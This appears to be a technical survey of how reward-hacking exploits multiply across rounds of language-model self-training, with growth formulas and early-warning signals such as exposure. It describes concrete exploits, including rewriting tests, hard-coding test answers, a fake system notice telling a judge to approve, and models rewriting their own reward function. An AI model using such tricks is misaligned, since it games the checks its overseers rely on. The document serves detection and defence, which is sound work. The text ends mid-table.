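# Early warning signs that an exploit is spreading in iterative self-training

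## Self-training loops, exploits and what counts as an early warning

Iterative self-training methods improve a language model with its own outputs. Developers have the model answer a large set of prompts many times, score the answers automatically, fine-tune the model on the best-scoring ones, and repeat the cycle with the new model. These methods are common and simpler than full reinforcement learning. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used only this approach for the reinforcement stage of its early chat models and later added an online method on top. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes four such rounds of training for ByteDance's image-and-text model, and *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) places a pass of the same kind between two stages of reinforcement learning.

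The automatic score only approximates what the developers want. An exploit is a kind of answer that earns a high score without doing the task. If one appears, selection keeps it and fine-tuning trains the model to produce it, so the next batch may contain more of it. An exploit can start out rare and become most of what the model writes. Developers need to know whether any measurement shows this growth while the exploit is still rare and they can still repair the scoring or throw out the data.

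### One round, step by step

A round has four steps. First, the current model produces several answers to each prompt. A grader then scores them. The grader may be a suite of software tests, a reward model (a network trained on human choices between pairs of answers), a second language model acting as judge, or a rubric (a list of criteria that a judge checks). The third step selects a set of high-scoring answers, and the fourth uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train the model to reproduce them. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) gives typical sizes: 2,048 prompts with 32 answers each, or 65,536 answers in all. The model trains on the best answer to each prompt, 2,048 in total, and then the next round begins.

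That rule, keeping the highest-scoring of n answers to each prompt, is best-of-n filtering. It is a relative standard: every prompt contributes an answer, even a prompt on which all n were poor. A variant ranks all answers to all prompts together. In a worked example by Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on post-training, with five prompts and four answers each, the per-prompt rule keeps a 0.6 from the weakest prompt. The overall ranking drops that prompt and takes a second answer, scored 0.7, from an easier one. (People also use "best-of-n" for picking the best answer at the moment of use. That leaves the model unchanged, so it cannot spread an exploit from round to round.)

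Rejection-sampling fine-tuning usually means keeping every answer that meets an absolute standard, so most of the kept answers come from easy prompts. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, sampled 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems and kept the 7,961 distinct correct ones. Only 595 came from the hard problems, which made up a third of the problem set. The term is used loosely, though, and *Llama 2* uses "rejection sampling" for a best-of-n rule.

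Expert iteration repeats a cycle of sampling answers from the current model, filtering them with either kind of selection, and training on the result. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) sampled 96 answers per maths question, removed wrong and duplicate ones, fine-tuned on the rest, and repeated the process until accuracy on a validation set stopped rising. Models that had already had some supervised training levelled off after two rounds.

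The selection rule and the starting point of each round both affect how likely an exploit is to spread. Under best-of-n, a single exploit with the top score displaces every honest answer to its prompt. Under a pass/fail rule, it is kept alongside the honest answers that passed, so its share depends on how many there were. On a prompt the model cannot solve, it may be the only answer kept. Havrilla and colleagues restarted each round from the original pretrained model, so a habit could pass from one round to the next only through the data. The 2,048-prompt recipe continues from the current model, so a habit can also persist in the weights.

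Most recent experiments on the spread of exploits use a different method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of online reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update pushes the model towards that answer or, if it is negative, away from it. If all answers in a group score the same, the model learns nothing from them. With a pass/fail grader and groups of eight, a lone pass gets an advantage of about 2.5, while each of seven passes gets about 0.35, so an exploit that the grader accepts is reinforced most strongly where the model otherwise fails. Rejection sampling never pushes the model away from an answer because, as Chaudhry points out, it uses only successes, whereas GRPO also uses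 failed answers. Chaudhry's iterated version of rejection sampling refreshed its samples three times, while GRPO refreshed them 300 times.

### Exploits, graders and gold checks

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the grader is a test suite that tries the function on two lists. A program that recognizes those two lists and returns stored answers passes both tests without sorting anything. This is an exploit, a kind of output that the training grader scores highly although it fails the intended task. Testing the program on a thousand random lists would expose it. That larger test is a gold check if the developers keep it out of training and use it only to measure.

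In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment where a model gets an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, and may edit both. It can solve the puzzle or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The training grader checks only whether the test passes, while a hidden check evaluates the arithmetic against the original puzzle. The team collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed, a standard way of cleaning training data. About 1.2% of those, roughly 190 solutions, were exploits. The data came from another model, so this was one round of selection without the self-training loop. But it shows why filtering by score cannot remove exploits, since they score highly too.

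Cruder exploits work on language-model judges. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked seven judges to mark answers to 471 maths problems. One of them, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted a lone opening brace as the correct answer to 84.7% of the problems.

Gold checks vary considerably in reliability. For maths problems, Lyu and colleagues used a rule that compares the final answer with the reference, and it agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 responses. No such rule exists for medical advice. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a stronger language model from a different developer as their gold judge, and they warn that it is not ground truth. It cost 20 times as much as the training judge, and cost is the usual reason for not training on the better measure. A gold check can also be an audit after the fact. *K2-Horizon* (2026),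 a report on a family of open models, includes a review of passing runs on a coding benchmark to see whether they really solved the task.

An exploit differs from an honest mistake in that the grader can be relied on to pass it again. A sorting function with a bug normally fails the tests, earns no reward and is left out of the training data. If it passes by luck, it enters the data as a wrong answer, but it will spread only if the same bug keeps passing. Intent is a poor way to tell the two apart. In *reward hacking indicators*, EleutherAI fine-tuned a model on coding exploits and searched the model's reasoning in successful exploits for words such as "cheat" or "bypass". At an early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 exploits had no such word, compared with 16.7% of 192 at a later one. Most of the early exploits therefore looked like accidents, even though the grader reliably passed them.

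The other pattern that resembles an exploit is a style habit. Selection rules often favour a style as well as a result. For example, *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on a model for weather questions, keeps at most two fully correct answers per question and prefers shorter ones. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), three small models drifted modestly towards one style of solution over two rounds of expert iteration. This did no harm, and their accuracy rose slightly. A habit becomes an exploit when it earns the score regardless of the quality of the work. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that opens every reply with a bulleted summary and so meets the criterion "well-organized" whatever the reply contains.

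A grader can be wrong without creating an exploit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a grader adds the same bonus to every answer, it still ranks them correctly, so selection doesn't change. Errors do damage when they favour one kind of answer. Africa and Mani (2026) give a condition for this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. If the chance that an answer is bad never falls as its score rises, the top-scoring of k answers is at least as likely to be bad as a random one, and the risk does not shrink as k grows. If that chance never rises with the score, the top-scoring answer is at most as likely to be bad as a random one, and the risk does not increase with k.

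### What makes a warning early

Economists classify indicators by their timing, and their terms are also useful for training runs. A leading indicator changes before the exploit becomes common, a coincident indicator changes as the exploit spreads, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards.

A warning is early or late relative to onset, the first round or step at which the exploit's frequency passes a stated threshold. Thresholds range from a five-point rise, used by Lyu and colleagues, to half of all outputs, used in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026). Takeover is the later stage at which the exploit makes up most of the outputs. Lead time is the number of rounds or steps between a signal's alarm and onset. A signal has missed if onset arrives with no alarm before it, and an alarm is false if no onset follows.

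The signs that people tend to notice mostly come too late. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) lists a sudden drop in accuracy on held-out problems and a sudden jump in the KL penalty, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. At best, both appear while the exploit is taking over. A short run time is a lagging sign, visible only after the exploit has taken over. The main training runs of Lyu and colleagues took 4.8 hours on average, but 2.7 hours when an exploit took over, because the answers had become so short.

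During a run, it can be hard to tell whether an alarm is false or whether dismissing it would mean missing a real exploit. In the coding experiments of *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models first tried to rewrite their tests and failed, then went back to solving problems legitimately, and later tried rewriting the tests again and succeeded. An alarm in the first phase would have looked false throughout the second, and a team that dismissed it then would have been unprepared for the third.

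Training in rounds also changes how much lead time a warning can give. If a loop levels off after two rounds, as it did for Havrilla and colleagues, the warning may come only one round ahead, whereas a GRPO run might offer dozens of steps. But the selected set exists as a file before any training on it starts, so a team that finds an exploit in the file can delete the examples that contain it before the model learns from them.

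### Why the training score is no warning

Every team already watches the average training score. It rises when the model improves, and it rises when the model cheats.

If 400 of 1,000 programs pass the tests in one round of the sorting task and 450 pass in the next, the average score rises from 0.40 to 0.45 whether the 50 extra programs sort their input or return stored answers. The average within the selected set is even less useful, because with a pass/fail grader it is 1.0 in every round. A rare exploit is also hard to detect from the overall average. If it accounts for one output in a thousand, it can raise the average by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which would be lost in the ordinary variation between batches.

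Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical rubrics. Every 20 steps, they had both the training judge and the gold judge score its answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, and the model really was improving. Then the gold score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell more than 21 points from its peak within the 600 steps. A fixed bias in the training judge could not produce this pattern, because it would shift a curve up or down without changing its shape.

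Reward has also risen without a matching gain in accuracy in other settings. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a model only for the format of its answers about charts. The reward grew 4.7-fold, while accuracy grew 1.1-fold. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

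Plotting a gold score next to the training score is a sound way to diagnose an exploit, but it tends to give a late warning. According to *Predictable GRPO* (2026), the training reward and the held-out reward level off together in a healthy run, and a gap between them indicates a problem. However, the average gold score starts to fall only once the exploit lowers it by more than the rest of the model's learning raises it.

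### Five candidates

Three signals might give an earlier warning. The first is tail frequency, a count of how often a rare kind of output appears, either in all samples or among the highest-scoring ones, where an exploit should be over-represented. The second is loss of diversity. If one template keeps scoring highest, the outputs grow alike, and Yang and colleagues saw their model collapse into template-like answers late in training. Ordinary learning also narrows a model's outputs, though. The third is grader disagreement. An exploit fitted to one grader's flaws may fail with another, so a growing number of outputs on which two graders differ could reveal it without reference answers.

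Research has added two more, exposure and probes. Exposure, which Lyu and colleagues introduced, is the rate at which the current model produces an exploit multiplied by the rate at which the grader accepts it. Both rates can be measured before training begins. Probes target exploits too rare to appear in normal sampling. EleutherAI, for instance, gives the model the opening words of reasoning that leads to an exploit, then uses its continuations to estimate how likely it is to reach the exploit unaided. Exposure, probes and the simplest form of a count in the tail all require someone to have already identified the exploit. Diversity and grader disagreement are more likely than these three to react to an exploit nobody has thought of, because they don't have this requirement.

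## How a rare exploit multiplies from one round to the next

The selection rule largely determines how fast an exploit grows. Best-of-n filtering can increase an exploit's share of a model's answers from one in a thousand to almost all of them in two rounds. Exploits usually spread more slowly under pass/fail filtering, which leaves the ratio of exploits to correct answers unchanged on any single prompt. Growth then has to come from differences between prompts, or from training on one prompt changing the answers to others.

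### Best-of-n filtering

Suppose a model produces an exploit with probability p on every prompt, and the exploit always gets the top score. It then wins a prompt unless all n answers are free of it. One answer is free of it with probability 1 − p, and all n are with probability (1 − p)^n, so the exploit's share of the selected set is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.1% and n = 64, exploits make up 6.2% of the selected set. If fine-tuning copies that set exactly, the new model also produces the exploit 6.2% of the time, and exploits make up 98.3% of the next selected set. With n = 8, the same growth takes four rounds, with shares of 0.8%, 6.2%, 40% and 98.3%.

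The same percentages appear in both sequences because putting one round's result into the next multiplies the exponents. After t rounds, the exploit's share of outputs is 1 − (1 − p)^(n^t), so two rounds of best-of-64 have the same effect as four rounds of best-of-8. While the exploit is rare, each round multiplies its share by about n, so a low starting rate delays the spread only a little. With n = 8, an exploit that starts at one in a million passes half of all outputs in the seventh round, and one that starts at one in a thousand does so in the fourth.

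Because real batches are finite, when this growth starts depends on chance. In the recipe with 2,048 prompts and 32 answers each, an exploit with a propensity of one in a million has about a 6% chance of appearing in a given round. If it appears once and is selected as the best answer to its prompt, it makes up 0.05% of the selected set, almost 500 times its previous rate. Under exact copying, the next two selected sets contain 1.6% and 39%. A team could therefore see no sign of the exploit for a dozen rounds and then have two rounds to act.

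Assuming that an exploit is equally likely on every prompt can overstate its growth. If it appears in 1% of samples on a tenth of prompts and never on the rest, its overall rate is still 0.1%, but best-of-64 selects it on 4.7% of prompts instead of 6.2%, and its share can't pass 10% until it spreads to other prompts.

The exploit may also fail to win every time. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a noisier rule. Each of K candidates has a weight that rises with its score, and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the total. No output's share can grow more than K-fold in a round. For a rare exploit with w times the weight of an honest answer, their formula gives growth of Kw/(w + K − 1). If w is 4, the exploit's share grows 2.9-fold with 8 candidates and 3.8-fold with 64. Drawing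 more candidates therefore speeds up an exploit much less when selection is noisy than when the exploit reliably wins.

### When fine-tuning copies imperfectly

Fine-tuning rarely reproduces its data exactly, and the effect on the exploit depends on where the rest of the model's behaviour comes from. If each round continues from the current model and moves it only halfway towards the selected set, the exploit still takes over, but more slowly. If half of the model's behaviour comes from the original model, the exploit's share can't rise much above half. Ferbach and colleagues analysed this second case as a training mixture of selected outputs and reference data. Havrilla and colleagues restarted every round from the original model, and the same limit applies to such a loop if fine-tuning moves the model only halfway towards the selected set.

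| Rounds completed | Best-of-64, exact copying | Best-of-8, exact copying | Best-of-8, halfway from the current model | Best-of-8, halfway from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 98% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 3 | ~100% | 40% | 8.4% | 6.9% |
| 4 | ~100% | 98% | 29% | 22% |
| 5 | ~100% | ~100% | 62% | 43% |
| 6 | ~100% | ~100% | 81% | 49% |

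With a fixed reference, the exploit also stays rare if less than one part in n of the new model's behaviour comes from the selected set, because dilution then reduces the exploit by a larger factor than selection increases it. With n = 8 and a tenth of the behaviour coming from selection, an exploit that starts at 0.1% levels off at about 0.4%. Most self-training recipes use far more of their own data than that.

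Khalifa and colleagues offer some evidence on how real models copy exploits. They fine-tuned models for five epochs on filtered data, of which 1.2% were exploits. Afterwards the models' exploit rate was close to zero, which is compatible with copying the exploits at exactly 1.2% or with copying them less often. The exploits in the data still affected later training. Within 100 steps of GRPO, most of the models had begun to use the exploit, and the worst two ended above 96%. When the team removed the exploits from the fine-tuning data for one of those two and repeated the GRPO run, its rate stayed near zero throughout.

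The fine-tuning data also influenced which exploit grew. That model almost always overrode the checking function, one of the tricks in its training data. A smaller model that skipped this fine-tuning and started with GRPO found a different exploit, which was to change the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

### Pass/fail filtering keeps ratios

If a model answers a prompt correctly 40% of the time, uses an exploit 0.1% of the time and otherwise fails, a pass/fail grader that accepts both correct answers and exploits removes only the failures. Exploits then make up 0.25% of the selected answers (0.1 out of 40.1), though there are still 400 correct answers for each exploit. If the model learns to reproduce the selected answers in exactly these proportions, every answer in the next round passes, and the exploit's share stays at 0.25% in all later rounds.

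If an update multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on the answer's score, the probabilities of two answers with equal scores stay in the same ratio. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) used this as their baseline for what training with an imperfect grader should do. They ran 400 such updates, and the exploits' share of accepted answers stayed constant to within a hundred-millionth. Ferbach and colleagues proved a related result for their noisy version of best-of-n. After many rounds, only the top-scoring outputs survive, in the proportions they had at the start.

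On a single prompt, an exploit becomes more common relative to correct answers only if it scores higher than they do, which can't happen with a pass/fail grader. But if the grader accepts correct answers every time and the exploit only 80% of the time, the ratio of exploits to correct answers falls by a fifth each round.

### Hard prompts and one answer per prompt

Because a training set mixes prompts of different difficulty, an exploit can spread even while every ratio stays constant. Suppose there are 50 easy prompts and 50 hard ones, with 100 answers to each. On each easy prompt, 79 answers are correct, 1 is an exploit and 20 fail. On each hard prompt, 1 is correct, 1 is an exploit and 98 fail. Exploits are 1% of all answers.

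The filter keeps 4,000 answers to easy prompts and 100 to hard ones. Exploits account for 100 of the 4,100, or 2.4%. If the model then copies the accepted answers to each prompt exactly, it uses the exploit on 1.25% of its attempts at easy prompts and 50% of its attempts at hard ones. Exploits then make up 25.6% of all attempts and 25.6% of the next selected set. The ratio of exploits to other accepted answers hasn't changed on any prompt. The overall share rises because hard prompts now supply as many accepted answers as easy ones, and half of the accepted answers to hard prompts are exploits.

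In the same round, the rate of correct answers rises from 40% to 74%. A team comparing gold scores would see a large improvement even as exploits grew from one in a hundred outputs to one in four.

Li and colleagues point out that a pooled figure can mislead because it can rise while nothing changes within any prompt. In their experiments, pure filtering raised the exploits' share of all accepted answers by 5.7 percentage points in this way. They therefore calculated the share for each prompt and averaged the results. This is the right correction for studying what an algorithm does, but a developer should still care about the pooled figure because the model does produce more exploits.

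The example assumes that the model learns the hard prompts as thoroughly as the easy ones, although the hard prompts supply only 100 of the 4,100 training examples. Many teams correct this imbalance by keeping one accepted answer per prompt. Each easy prompt then contributes one answer, as do the roughly 43 of 50 hard prompts that have at least one accepted answer. Half of the answers from the hard prompts are exploits, so exploits make up 24% of the first selected set, ten times their share when teams keep every accepted answer.

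Tie-breaking also affects how an exploit multiplies. A rule that prefers the shortest accepted answer, like the one used for the weather model Zephyrus-R1, turns a pass/fail score back into a ranking. If the exploit is shorter than the correct solutions, it is selected whenever it appears, and the best-of-n formula applies again. Removing duplicates reduces the share of an exploit with fixed wording, because it keeps only one of twenty identical copies but all of twenty differently worded correct solutions.

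### Parameters shared across prompts

The arithmetic above treats prompts separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one prompt changes the answers to others. Li and colleagues built a task small enough to measure this effect exactly. Its prompts are the 64 multiplications of two digits from 2 to 9. An answer is any two-digit string, so the team could compute the probability of all 100 possible answers at every step. The grader accepts the correct product and, on each prompt, one designated wrong string. The team varied how many prompts share the same wrong string, from one to all 64. The grader accepts the same number of wrong answers in every condition, so an audit that counts grader errors would find no difference between them.

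The model, a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, started with 44% accuracy, and exploits made up 12.8% of its accepted answers. The team trained it for 400 steps with a policy-gradient method, which raises the probability of answers that score above average and lowers the rest. When every prompt had its own wrong string, exploits fell to 2.5% of accepted answers and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all prompts shared one string, exploits rose to 16.0% of accepted answers and accuracy reached 84.0%.

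That last increase is uncertain, because the ten runs ended between 2% and 56%, with a median below the starting value. The contrast between a string that works on every prompt and strings that work on only one is much better supported. At a learning rate three times higher, all ten runs amplified the string that worked on every prompt, by an average of 60 percentage points, and all ten still suppressed the strings that worked on one. With GRPO, the exploits' share fell by 10 points when each string worked on one prompt and rose by 66 when one string worked on all of them. The share began to grow rather than shrink when about 27% of the prompts shared a string.

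To confirm that shared weights were responsible, the team gave each prompt its own copy of the network. With separate copies, the number of prompts sharing a string made no measurable difference, and accuracy reached 95.9% even with a string that worked on every prompt.

Training raises the string's probability on prompts where the grader accepts it and lowers it where the grader rejects it. Because all prompts share the same weights, some of each change carries over to other prompts. In the simplest case, where the model produces the string equally often on every prompt, the string becomes more common if the fraction of prompts where the grader accepts it is greater than the model's current pass rate. At a pass rate of 50%, the grader must accept it on more than 32 of the 64 prompts. At 90%, it must accept it on at least 58. This threshold rises as the model improves, so an exploit can grow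 early in training and shrink later. Li and colleagues stress that other effects in their model are about as large as this one, so the rule suggests whether an exploit will grow or shrink but can't predict where it will end up.

Round-based training has a similar threshold if fine-tuning teaches the exploit as a general habit, at the same rate on old and new prompts. If the exploit works on a fraction u of prompts and honest attempts pass at rate c, a filter that keeps every accepted answer retains a fraction u of the exploits and a fraction c of the honest attempts. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the exploit by u/c, so the exploit becomes more common when u is larger than c. If the exploit works on every prompt and honest attempts pass half the time, its odds double each round, and its share of attempts rises from 0.1% to 50% in ten rounds.

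This is consistent with the single-prompt result, where growth stopped because the pass rate reached 100% after one round. If each round brings new problems as hard as the last, honest attempts keep failing at the old rate while the exploit keeps working as well as before, so the exploit's share continues to grow.

Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to the grader. One stopped it from accepting a wrong string that had worked on every prompt, and the other stopped it from accepting separate wrong strings that had each worked on only one. Both repairs eliminated the same number of errors, but accuracy after training was higher with the first, by 8 points at the usual learning rate and 38 at the higher one. A team with limited time should therefore prioritize errors that a single behavior can exploit on every prompt.

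The experiment is tiny, and the team planted the wrong strings during earlier supervised training, so the model didn't discover them. Li and colleagues suggest their result may explain why the exploit in Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles spread so easily, because rewriting the test works on every puzzle. They haven't tested this on larger language models.

### When correctness falls while acceptance rises

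Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a more general condition for growth. They considered idealised training that follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate in very small steps, with a grader that accepts every correct answer. Let q be the exploits' share of accepted answers. Let h, g and r be the average directions in which the weights would have to move to make exploits, correct answers and rejected answers more likely. The share q grows exactly when

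(h − g)·(g − r) + q|h − g|² > 0.

The first term, leakage, measures a side effect of ordinary learning. It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers, and negative if they favour correct answers over exploits. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It grows with q because exploits contribute to the reward signal in proportion to how often they occur.

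When an exploit appears in one accepted answer in a thousand, hack bias is close to zero, so leakage almost entirely determines whether the exploit grows or shrinks. If leakage is negative, the exploit shrinks. With the same directions but a larger q, hack bias can outweigh the same leakage and make the exploit grow. A team therefore can't infer from an exploit's decline at 1% that it would also decline at 30%.

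The number of correct answers may not fall at first, even as exploits make up a growing share of accepted answers. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the exploits' share of accepted answers rises from 20% to 30%. Accepted correct answers then rise from 40% to 42% of all answers. If the exploits' share had risen to 40% instead, correct answers would have fallen to 36%. Moya and colleagues saw both patterns in simulations with a simple model. Correctness improved when exploits began at 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they began at 30%, and fell from the start when they began at 50%.

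They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed. Supervised training used equal numbers of correct answers and exploits, along with some rejected answers. If GRPO had acted as a pure filter, about half of the final answers would have been correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The result shows how far real training can depart from constant ratios, but it is weak evidence about the rare stage because exploits were common from the start.

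Another of their results shows that no early-warning method can determine from the training record alone whether the grader is accepting wrong answers. If two hypothetical worlds have the same prompts, model and grader, but some accepted answers are wrong in only one of them, training proceeds identically in both because it never uses the truth about correctness. A monitor with access only to the training record, including all outputs, scores and gradients, must therefore raise alarms equally often in both worlds. To do better, it needs outside information, such as a description of the exploit, a second grader or some gold labels. A modest amount may be enough to act on. When Moya and colleagues checked a quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and used the labels to adjust training, the same model reached 95.2% correct.

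### Early experiments with expert iteration

Two experiments from 2024 trained models on exploits in rounds. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* describes 15 rounds of best-of-5 filtering with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each round used 100 prompts from each of four training sets, in which an undesirable answer, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, earned the highest score. On four sets not used in training, exploits became 2.6 times as frequent on average. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on an email task to 19 on a task where the model could choose code written only to pass the tests. The model also reasoned more often about how someone would evaluate its answer, which may be how the exploits spread to such different tasks.

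In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious exploits. For each task in turn, they sampled answers, kept those above a score threshold and fine-tuned the latest model on them. They compared ordinary sampling with sampling in which the model saw its score, reflected on it and tried again, up to five times. In two of three runs with reflection, the final model sometimes rewrote its own reward function, a task it had never trained on. This never happened with ordinary sampling, but two of those three runs stopped early because too few answers passed the threshold.

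Their results also show that the sampling procedure can introduce an exploit that almost never appears in normal use. In one task, the model could edit a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The untrained model never did this in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of the sessions with reflection. Best-of-n filtering can multiply only the exploits that sampling produces, but a loop that retries failed problems may start with a far higher p than the rate measured in single attempts.

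Neither experiment tests how a rare exploit competes with correct answers. The tasks in both rewarded gaming by design, and McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge that gaming would probably make up only a small part of the selected data in realistic training.

### What carries over from GRPO

With pass/fail scores, GRPO and rejection sampling initially update the model in similar directions. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes rejection sampling as a special case of the basic policy-gradient method, with a score of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest. GRPO also subtracts the group average, which reduces noise but barely affects the average direction of the update on a prompt. Rejection sampling trains only on successes, but raising their probability takes probability away from other answers. The competition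 between prompts that Li and colleagues found should therefore also occur in round-based training, at least in the first steps on each new batch.

The methods differ in how much weight they give to hard prompts. Because GRPO divides by the spread of scores, its total upward push on accepted answers is proportional to the square root of V(1 − V) on a prompt with pass rate V. For the mixed pool of easy and hard prompts, this gives the following shares in the first round:

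| Training rule | Exploits' share of what the rule reinforces |
|---|---|
| Keep every accepted answer | 2.4% |
| GRPO | about 14% |
| Keep one accepted answer per prompt | 24% |
| Best-of-100, if the exploit outscores correct answers | 63% |

GRPO results on hard prompts probably overstate the danger for a loop that keeps every accepted answer and understate it for one that keeps a single answer per prompt. Best-of-n also selects the top-scoring answer however small its lead. If an exploit scores 0.91 and every honest answer scores 0.90, the selected set contains only the exploit, whereas GRPO would reinforce both almost equally.

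Evidence on the value of failed answers is mixed. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with rejection sampling that drew new answers at every iteration. On a 7-billion-parameter maths model, GRPO reached an average accuracy of 56.3%, plain rejection sampling 52.3% and an improved version 56.1%. Rejection sampling learned faster at first, but its outputs lost variety sooner. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap on a half-billion-parameter model. GRPO raised its average on English maths benchmarks from 19.8% to 25.6%, while rejection sampling lowered it to 8.7%. On a model three times larger, the two methods were within about a point of each other. Both studies measured accuracy on maths problems, so they show that the two methods can produce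 similarly accurate models, but not that exploits spread at similar speeds under both.

GRPO also stops learning when every answer passes. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), for example, a run with a simple pass/fail check had no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps. A round-based loop keeps fine-tuning on accepted answers even when they all pass. If the model copied those answers exactly, the exploit's share would not change, but real fine-tuning might change it. A best-of-n loop with finely graded scores also keeps selecting among passing answers.

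The GRPO experiments are therefore a better guide to which exploits will grow than to how quickly they will grow. An exploit that works on most prompts, or that passes where honest attempts fail, should have an advantage under either method. But lead times measured in GRPO don't carry over to a best-of-64 loop, where a rise that takes a hundred GRPO steps can happen between two consecutive selected sets.

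## Exposure: how often an exploit is sampled and how often it is accepted

An exploit can spread only if the model produces it and the grader accepts it. Exposure is the exploit's propensity (the probability that the current model produces it) multiplied by its false-acceptance rate (the probability that the grader accepts it when it appears). If an exploit makes up 2% of answers and passes half the time, its exposure is 1%, and a batch of 1,000 answers will contain about ten rewarded copies.

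### Why one rate is not enough

Audits of graders usually measure only how often the grader is wrong. After reviewing 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude in *Checking the Checkers* that a grader's error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) give an example from arithmetic in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Their grader accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side, and accuracy stalled below its normal level. When they removed the margin on one side, either above or below the right answer, the grader accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, yet the trained models ended up less accurate.

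A grader can become easier to exploit as its measured accuracy improves. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares a small language model used as a judge with a version fine-tuned for judging. The fine-tuned version did well on a fixed set of answers, but training against it collapsed, mostly because the model being trained learned to submit single symbols and gibberish. Training against the original version stayed stable.

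An exploit may never spread if the model rarely samples it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a fixed bonus to a judge's score whenever an answer showed a chosen habit, such as praising itself or using certain words. The bonus was the same size in all eight main GRPO runs, but onset ranged from step 68 to step 478 in six of them, and the other two never reached onset. The team suspects that the model produced the habits rewarded in those two runs too rarely to discover the bonus.

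Checking the grader alone can give early warning of an exploit that any model can easily produce. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, models had to name the facts behind an access-control decision, and one grader did not penalize irrelevant facts. A test before training showed that this grader often scored padded answers higher. After training, the model cited about eight facts per answer, and the grader's score had reached 0.940 while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

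### A test with 14 exploits

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts which exploit a model will adopt first. They used 14 known ways of fooling a judge on maths problems, including a lone opening brace, the bare words "Thought process:" and a fake system notice telling the judge to approve the answer. They first measured how often each of seven judges accepted each exploit.

The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that almost never produced these exploits naturally, with only 19 appearing in 174,760 answers. They therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with exploits. Each exploit made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the team rotated these percentages across three versions of the data so that every exploit appeared at all three. This let them separate how often an exploit was produced from how often it was accepted, because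 the same judge could be used in one run where a given exploit was rare and another where it was common. The team then measured how often each fine-tuned model actually produced the exploits by sampling 4,000 answers to hard problems and 4,000 to easy ones.

The 36 main runs each consisted of 300 GRPO steps with 256 answers per step. Of these, 24 paired each of four judges with both hard and easy problems, nine tested three further judges on hard problems, and three were controls without planted exploits. At least one exploit reached onset in 12 runs. The first exploit to do so had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-acceptance rate in six and the highest propensity in two. In five runs, it ranked first on the product of the two rates without ranking first on either.

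False acceptance alone did better at the easier task of separating exploits that reached onset from those that did not. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, an exploit that reached onset ranked above one that didn't in 93.7% of comparisons by false acceptance, 84.7% by propensity and 97.4% by exposure. The judge's overall accuracy did worse than chance, at 37.9%. Exposure's main advantage is therefore that it identifies which of several accepted exploits will win.

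### One calculation

Planting 14 exploits at once replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, which is far more contamination than most teams would expect. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more tests with only two exploits each, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the data. In one of them, the judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the measurements before training were as follows:

| | Lone brace | "Thought process:" |
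|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 2.46% | 0.66% |
| False-acceptance rate | 69% | 86% |
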